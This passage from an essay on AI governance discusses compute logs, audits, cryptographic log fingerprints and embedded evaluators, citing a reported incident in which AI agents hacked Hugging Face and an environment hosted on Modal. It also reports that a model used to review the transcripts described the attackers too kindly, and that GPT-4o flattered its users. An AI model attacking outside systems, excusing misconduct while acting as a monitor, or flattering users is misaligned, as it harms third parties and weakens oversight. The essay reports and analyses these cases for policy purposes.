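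As conditions of that access, OpenAI chose the dates in scope, could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the outside analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own account to 37. The reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publication, so their report can't confirm it. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

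A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI didn't have to publish this much detail. Both are right, and the next company to have such an incident could refuse to give outsiders any access.

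### Who does the reading?

Few people can read records like these, and many of them have ties to the companies involved. Cohere's staff had a commercial interest in a fairer leaderboard. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted credits and depends on good relations with developers. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers with different interests can partly correct for one another's biases, but only if they can see the same data.

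Misreading can also harm innocent companies. In the July attack, agents broke into an environment that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and ran code on Modal's computers. Modal's own infrastructure wasn't compromised, but a reader who saw its name in the files might have accused it of a security failure. In a smaller mistake, the reviewers took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

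AI tools make reading records less work but can produce many false accusations. Suppose a log has 10,000 entries, of which 20 record violations, and a tool catches 90% of violations while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent entries. It will flag 18 violations and about 100 innocent entries, so roughly 85% of the flagged entries will be innocent. Somebody has to check each flagged entry before publishing.

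The best evidence on the accuracy of AI readers comes from the METR review, and it is mixed. When the reviewers searched for agents that had considered warning a human, the tool returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. On the second visit, their tools traced three of 15 messages about the attack to a transcript, but OpenAI later found six in the same files. One tool missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The reviewers think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though no human had that much time.

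The AI that analysed the transcripts also had something like a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It often adopted the attackers' point of view and described malicious acts too kindly. The reviewers found no case of it lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model for part of the work would be a sensible check, if the developer allowed it.

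Simpler tools have more predictable faults. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a library that lets AI assistants search the risk reports and audits of large platforms. It gives page references so that readers can check each passage. But it matches exact words, so it may miss passages that use different terms, and it can garble tables and footnotes. For *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a language model graded 25 real moderation entries and the author checked its work, but checking 3.8 billion entries this way would be unmanageable.

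### What makes a record usable

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) recommends that companies decide who a report is for before writing it, since an investor and a safety researcher need different facts. The main audience for a compute record would be the few specialists who can check it, and they can write a simpler version for everyone else.

Those specialists need definitions that stay the same from one report to the next. If a company has to change one, it should publish the figures under both definitions for a while, so that readers can tell how much of any change comes from the new definition. The definitions also have to cover every common case. The moderation database originally had no category for actions against an account rather than a single post, so platforms had to record them under categories meant for something else.

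The record also needs documentation that explains how the company produced each figure and what it left out. For a compute log, that would include the conversion rates between chips, the data centres covered, and any period when logging failed. The METR reviewers spent much of their second visit finding out how OpenAI had selected the first transcripts, which they could have learned on arrival from a page of documentation.

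A machine-readable format lets readers test every row instead of a handful. Before the EU standardised its summary reports, researchers had to compare them with the database by hand. Afterwards, Trujillo and colleagues could do much of the comparison with software, although differences between the two formats still made it harder. The standard format also made YouTube's implausible Dutch figure easy to find.

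Finally, companies and readers both need a way to correct mistakes. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI updated its published description of the attack, adding for example that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that such changes are a failure only if companies make them silently. A compute log should therefore keep the original entry beside the corrected one, with the date and reason for the change. If the label on mchen's job changes from "research" to "customer service" the week before an audit, readers should be able to see that.

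## What should be public, and what should only auditors see?

Keeping an old label beside the new one helps only people who can see the log, and developers don't want everyone to see it, partly for good reasons. The usual alternative is to show the log to an auditor and publish only her conclusions. That protects the company's secrets, but the public then has to rely on an auditor whose work it can't check.

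### The costs of publishing

Companies most often object that publication would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic treats information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A company could say that about any information, so its behaviour is better evidence of whether the concern is real. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and access to internal tools, but withheld the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic feared leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. Its worry seems to be real, because it withheld the architecture even though METR had already signed binding agreements.

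Secrets lose value over time, though. If Nesov is right that the methods of 2026 cut the compute needed for a given model to about a third, a competitor who read a two-year-old log would mostly learn outdated training methods. Publishing logs after a delay would therefore harm companies much less, but a company could break a cap and release the resulting model before the log became public.

Raw records can also help attackers. Anyone who read Dean and Larsen's mock log would learn that mchen runs research jobs with a dataset named "web-mix-v9", which is enough to write mchen a convincing fake email. Companies could remove most of this risk by replacing names with codes, since readers only need to be able to tell when the same person ran two jobs. Physical measurements are harder to make safe. Researchers have worked out AI models' architectures from the electromagnetic signals chips give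 off, so very detailed readings could reveal details that even METR can't see.

In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with names replaced by numbers. Within days, reporters at *The New York Times* had identified one woman from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot would reveal far more. Privacy is therefore a reason to publish customer entries only as totals, but it is hardly a reason to withhold research entries, since most of them describe the AI company's own jobs.

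Publishing incident reports may also discourage companies from writing them, or even from looking for problems. METR acknowledges this danger, according to *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an AI-written summary from Pulse Augur. Aviation faced a similar problem in 1975, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the scheme the next year and has since received well over a million reports. NASA removes identifying details before it publishes a report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

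Removing names would work less well for the handful of leading AI developers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish incidents that affected outsiders, with the company's name, and keep near misses confidential.

### Why not leave it to the auditors?

Letting an auditor read everything avoids most of these drawbacks. But the company usually chooses the auditor, decides what she sees and can stop inviting her.

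In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both said outside evaluators should have editorial independence. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One source said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

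Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In a mild example of this, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments. METR refuses payment but still depends on AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, without which METR couldn't do most of this work.

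An auditor can also be captured, meaning she comes to serve the company she is supposed to check. This is a fair concern in AI safety, a small field in which auditors and developers often share funders and former colleagues. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic's proposals rely on institutions that the company, its investors and their associates directly control. That claim is hard to reconcile with METR's right to publish findings that Anthropic can't veto.

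Even an honest auditor may miss things, and confidentiality hides her mistakes too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that less favoured evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

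An auditor can at least tell readers which conclusions they have to take on trust. Before reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages that the public version leaves out. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to indicate which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see. This is a big improvement on its early work with GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, confidentiality agreements for that work left METR with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found.

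Publication allows people to find problems even if neither the company nor the auditor would have thought to ask them. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* gives the example of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's own tests missed the problem, but outside experts who could see the testing method might have noticed the gap in the tests.

### One disputed project

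Suppose a company has agreed to spend at most 15% of its compute on capabilities research. Over two weeks it uses 10 million GPU-hours, and it reports 1.4 million (14%) as capabilities research and 1 million as safety and other research. The second figure includes 200,000 hours for a project listed as a safety test of coding agents. An analyst at a rival company hears that the project's tasks were written to train the next model. If so, capabilities research used 16% of the compute.

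If the company publishes its full log, the analyst can search it for the dataset's name. If the name appears in both the safety test and a later training job, she will have strong evidence within minutes. She would find nothing if the company had copied the tasks into a folder with a new name. The full log would also show her every other experiment her competitor ran that fortnight, so no company is likely to agree to this design.

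If the company publishes totals and an auditor checks the log, the public sees only "14%, verified". The auditor can open both datasets and ask the researchers what the tasks were for, so renaming a folder probably won't fool her. The analyst can only send her a tip. If the auditor answers that the label was correct, nobody outside can tell how carefully she checked.

The company could instead publish totals and a random sample, such as the 30 project descriptions in the VCAD proposal. The disputed project took a fifth of the hours in its group, so the analyst will almost certainly see it, but only as a paragraph the company wrote about a safety test. The log entries for the sampled projects would help her more, because she could ask where the dataset came from and where it went next.

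In the fourth design, the company publishes a new cryptographic commitment every fortnight, which is a short fingerprint of the log. A hash function produces this fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a string of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the log from the string, or to write a second log that has the same string. Anyone who later obtains the log can run it through the same function and compare the result with the published string.

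The company can also prove what one row contains without revealing the others. It computes a fingerprint for each row, combines the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left, which it publishes. To prove that a row belongs to a log of a million rows, it shows that row and about 20 fingerprints, one for each round of pairing. It should attach a random number to each row before computing the fingerprints. Otherwise a competitor could guess the contents of a neighbouring row and check whether the guess had the same fingerprint.

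In this dispute, the fingerprint matters only if the company changes the log after publishing the fingerprint. If the company responds to the analyst's complaint by deleting the dataset's name from the training job, the log will no longer match the fingerprint, and an auditor or a court that demands the log will notice. But if the company wrote a false label before publishing the fingerprint, the false log will still match.

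| What the company did | Full publication | Totals, audited log | Totals, random sample | Fingerprint only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled the project from the start | Caught if the dataset keeps its name | Caught if the auditor compares the datasets | Shown to readers, who may not recognise it | Missed |
| Changed the log after the complaint | Caught if somebody kept a copy | Caught if the auditor kept a copy | Caught only if the altered row was already public | Caught once somebody obtains the log |
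| Never logged the job | Missed without outside evidence | Perhaps caught through bills and interviews | Missed | Missed, but the company can't add the job later unnoticed |
| Persuaded the auditor to overlook it | Readers don't depend on the auditor | Missed | Readers have a small chance | Missed, but a second auditor can check the same log |

A company could adopt the last three designs together without giving away its research. The fingerprint takes almost no effort and reveals no secrets, so it is hard to think of a good reason to refuse it. It also makes the auditor easier to check, because a second auditor could confirm years later that she had the same log as the first.

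### What the current proposals would open up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed putting auditors inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He said they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also conceded that although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

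Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions from evaluators in the upper two tiers, but they may say publicly that they disagree.

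The ban on seeing architecture could make it harder to tell whether a model crosses a compute threshold. If the ban covers the number of active parameters, METR would have to estimate training compute from chip-hours alone, which is the less certain method.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. Apollo, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says OpenAI may redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Thezvi thinks the evaluators are well chosen but have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

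Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents publicly, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, reports UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). According to Hot Air, the most sensitive parts of a risk assessment would go to evaluators or regulators and might never be published.

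Two of the principles, the speed limit and pacing, would need good internal records. The speed limit would stop companies from using a much stronger new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version. An auditor checking compliance would need a log of which model each research job used. Safety work is exempt in both cases, so the company would again have a reason to relabel research. For pacing, a law could either limit the compute spent on capabilities or forbid companies from training and deploying models beyond a certain capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second option, under which compute allocation would matter less and test results would matter more.

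Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is more specific about what to publish. Developers would release summaries of their tests, a safety framework, reports on individual models and regular reports on their overall risk, and an outside evaluator would publish a review. The public would get a general description of the company's security, while a government agency could request the details. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* adds that the risk reports would appear at least every six months and that serious incidents would go to the agency within 15 days. The evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Anthropic's list for publication does not include compute logs or allocation reports.

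In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different disclosure, which would require companies to reveal how they use AI to develop new models. This would give the federal government a closer view of that work, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a record would be directly relevant to Amodei's speed limit.

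Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has written draft recommendations mainly with company reports and investors in mind. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both work with the group, say companies should disclose whatever is "material", meaning that omitting it could reasonably change a reader's decision. A jump in the research share from 20% to 60% would probably qualify, but a single job almost never would. The recommendations therefore support publishing standard totals but give little support for disclosing raw records.

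Advocates of open telemetry would start with hardware readings. Nvidia's chips already report their temperature, clock speed, power draw and memory use, and publicly funded computing centres could publish these readings along with the type of job that produced them. Researchers could then practise recognising a training run from the readings. In a 2026 workshop paper, Rahman and Tajdari did so with 98.2% accuracy when the operator was honest. A dishonest operator could fake the readings, because they come from software he controls. The Swiss cluster used for Apertus, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, could be the first to publish its readings, but nobody suspects it of gaming a limit. Even genuine readings wouldn't settle disputes over labels, such as the one about the coding agents.

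### Who would the rules protect?

David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. According to UA.News, critics found new support for the accusation in October 2026, when a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

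The charge is stronger against a licence or a power to block releases, which could stop a newcomer from releasing a model, than against a duty to publish the research share. Publication might still hurt a newcomer, since large rivals can afford more people to study its records.

Compliance also takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If logging and audits cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.04% for one with $50 billion. Anthropic's framework would exempt most small developers. It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

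Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objects to that feature. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that if rules apply only to companies with large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and use them to keep others out. His concern about who will be consulted is reasonable, but applying the rules to everyone would hurt start-ups more. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also favour regulating large developers, rather than particular models, because a rule based on a model's training compute may soon be out of date. Regulating developers suits compute allocation well because the log belongs to the company and covers all its models.

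Other critics think the proposals ask too little. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, so an accurate record of how a company built such a system would not address his objection.

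### What makes a company answer

The analyst with the tip about the coding-agent tasks still needs a way to make the company respond. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so investors can now sue it over false public statements, but securities law is poorly suited to enforcing a research cap. Investors generally have to show that the statement was false and important, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. They might welcome an extra two points of capabilities research, so they would have a case mainly if the share price fell when the truth came out.

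A fine doesn't depend on anyone's losses. Anthropic proposes civil penalties tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations. A 1% penalty would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue $500 million, 500 times the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. Amodei also wants to preserve ordinary liability, so a company that caused harm through carelessness could still be liable even if it had complied with the law. A victim who sues in the United States can demand relevant internal documents, so a private log may still be used in court. If the company had published a fingerprint of the log, the victim could check whether anyone had edited it since.

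The researchers who wrote the coding tasks know what they were for, and might say so if their jobs were safe. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it mainly covers those who assess or manage safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a mislabelled training job might not be covered, and breaking a voluntary cap isn't a breach of SB 53.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the new Congress would support whistleblower protection for AI staff and mandatory incident reports to Congress. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. He counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so supporters would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

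US financial regulators already have a right to demand answers. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission read companies' filings and write to the companies about anything unclear or inconsistent. The company has to reply, and the Commission later publishes both letters, apart from passages it has agreed to keep confidential. An AI agency could handle the analyst's tip in the same way. The AI company would have to state in writing whether it had written the tasks to train its next model, but it wouldn't have to show her the dataset.
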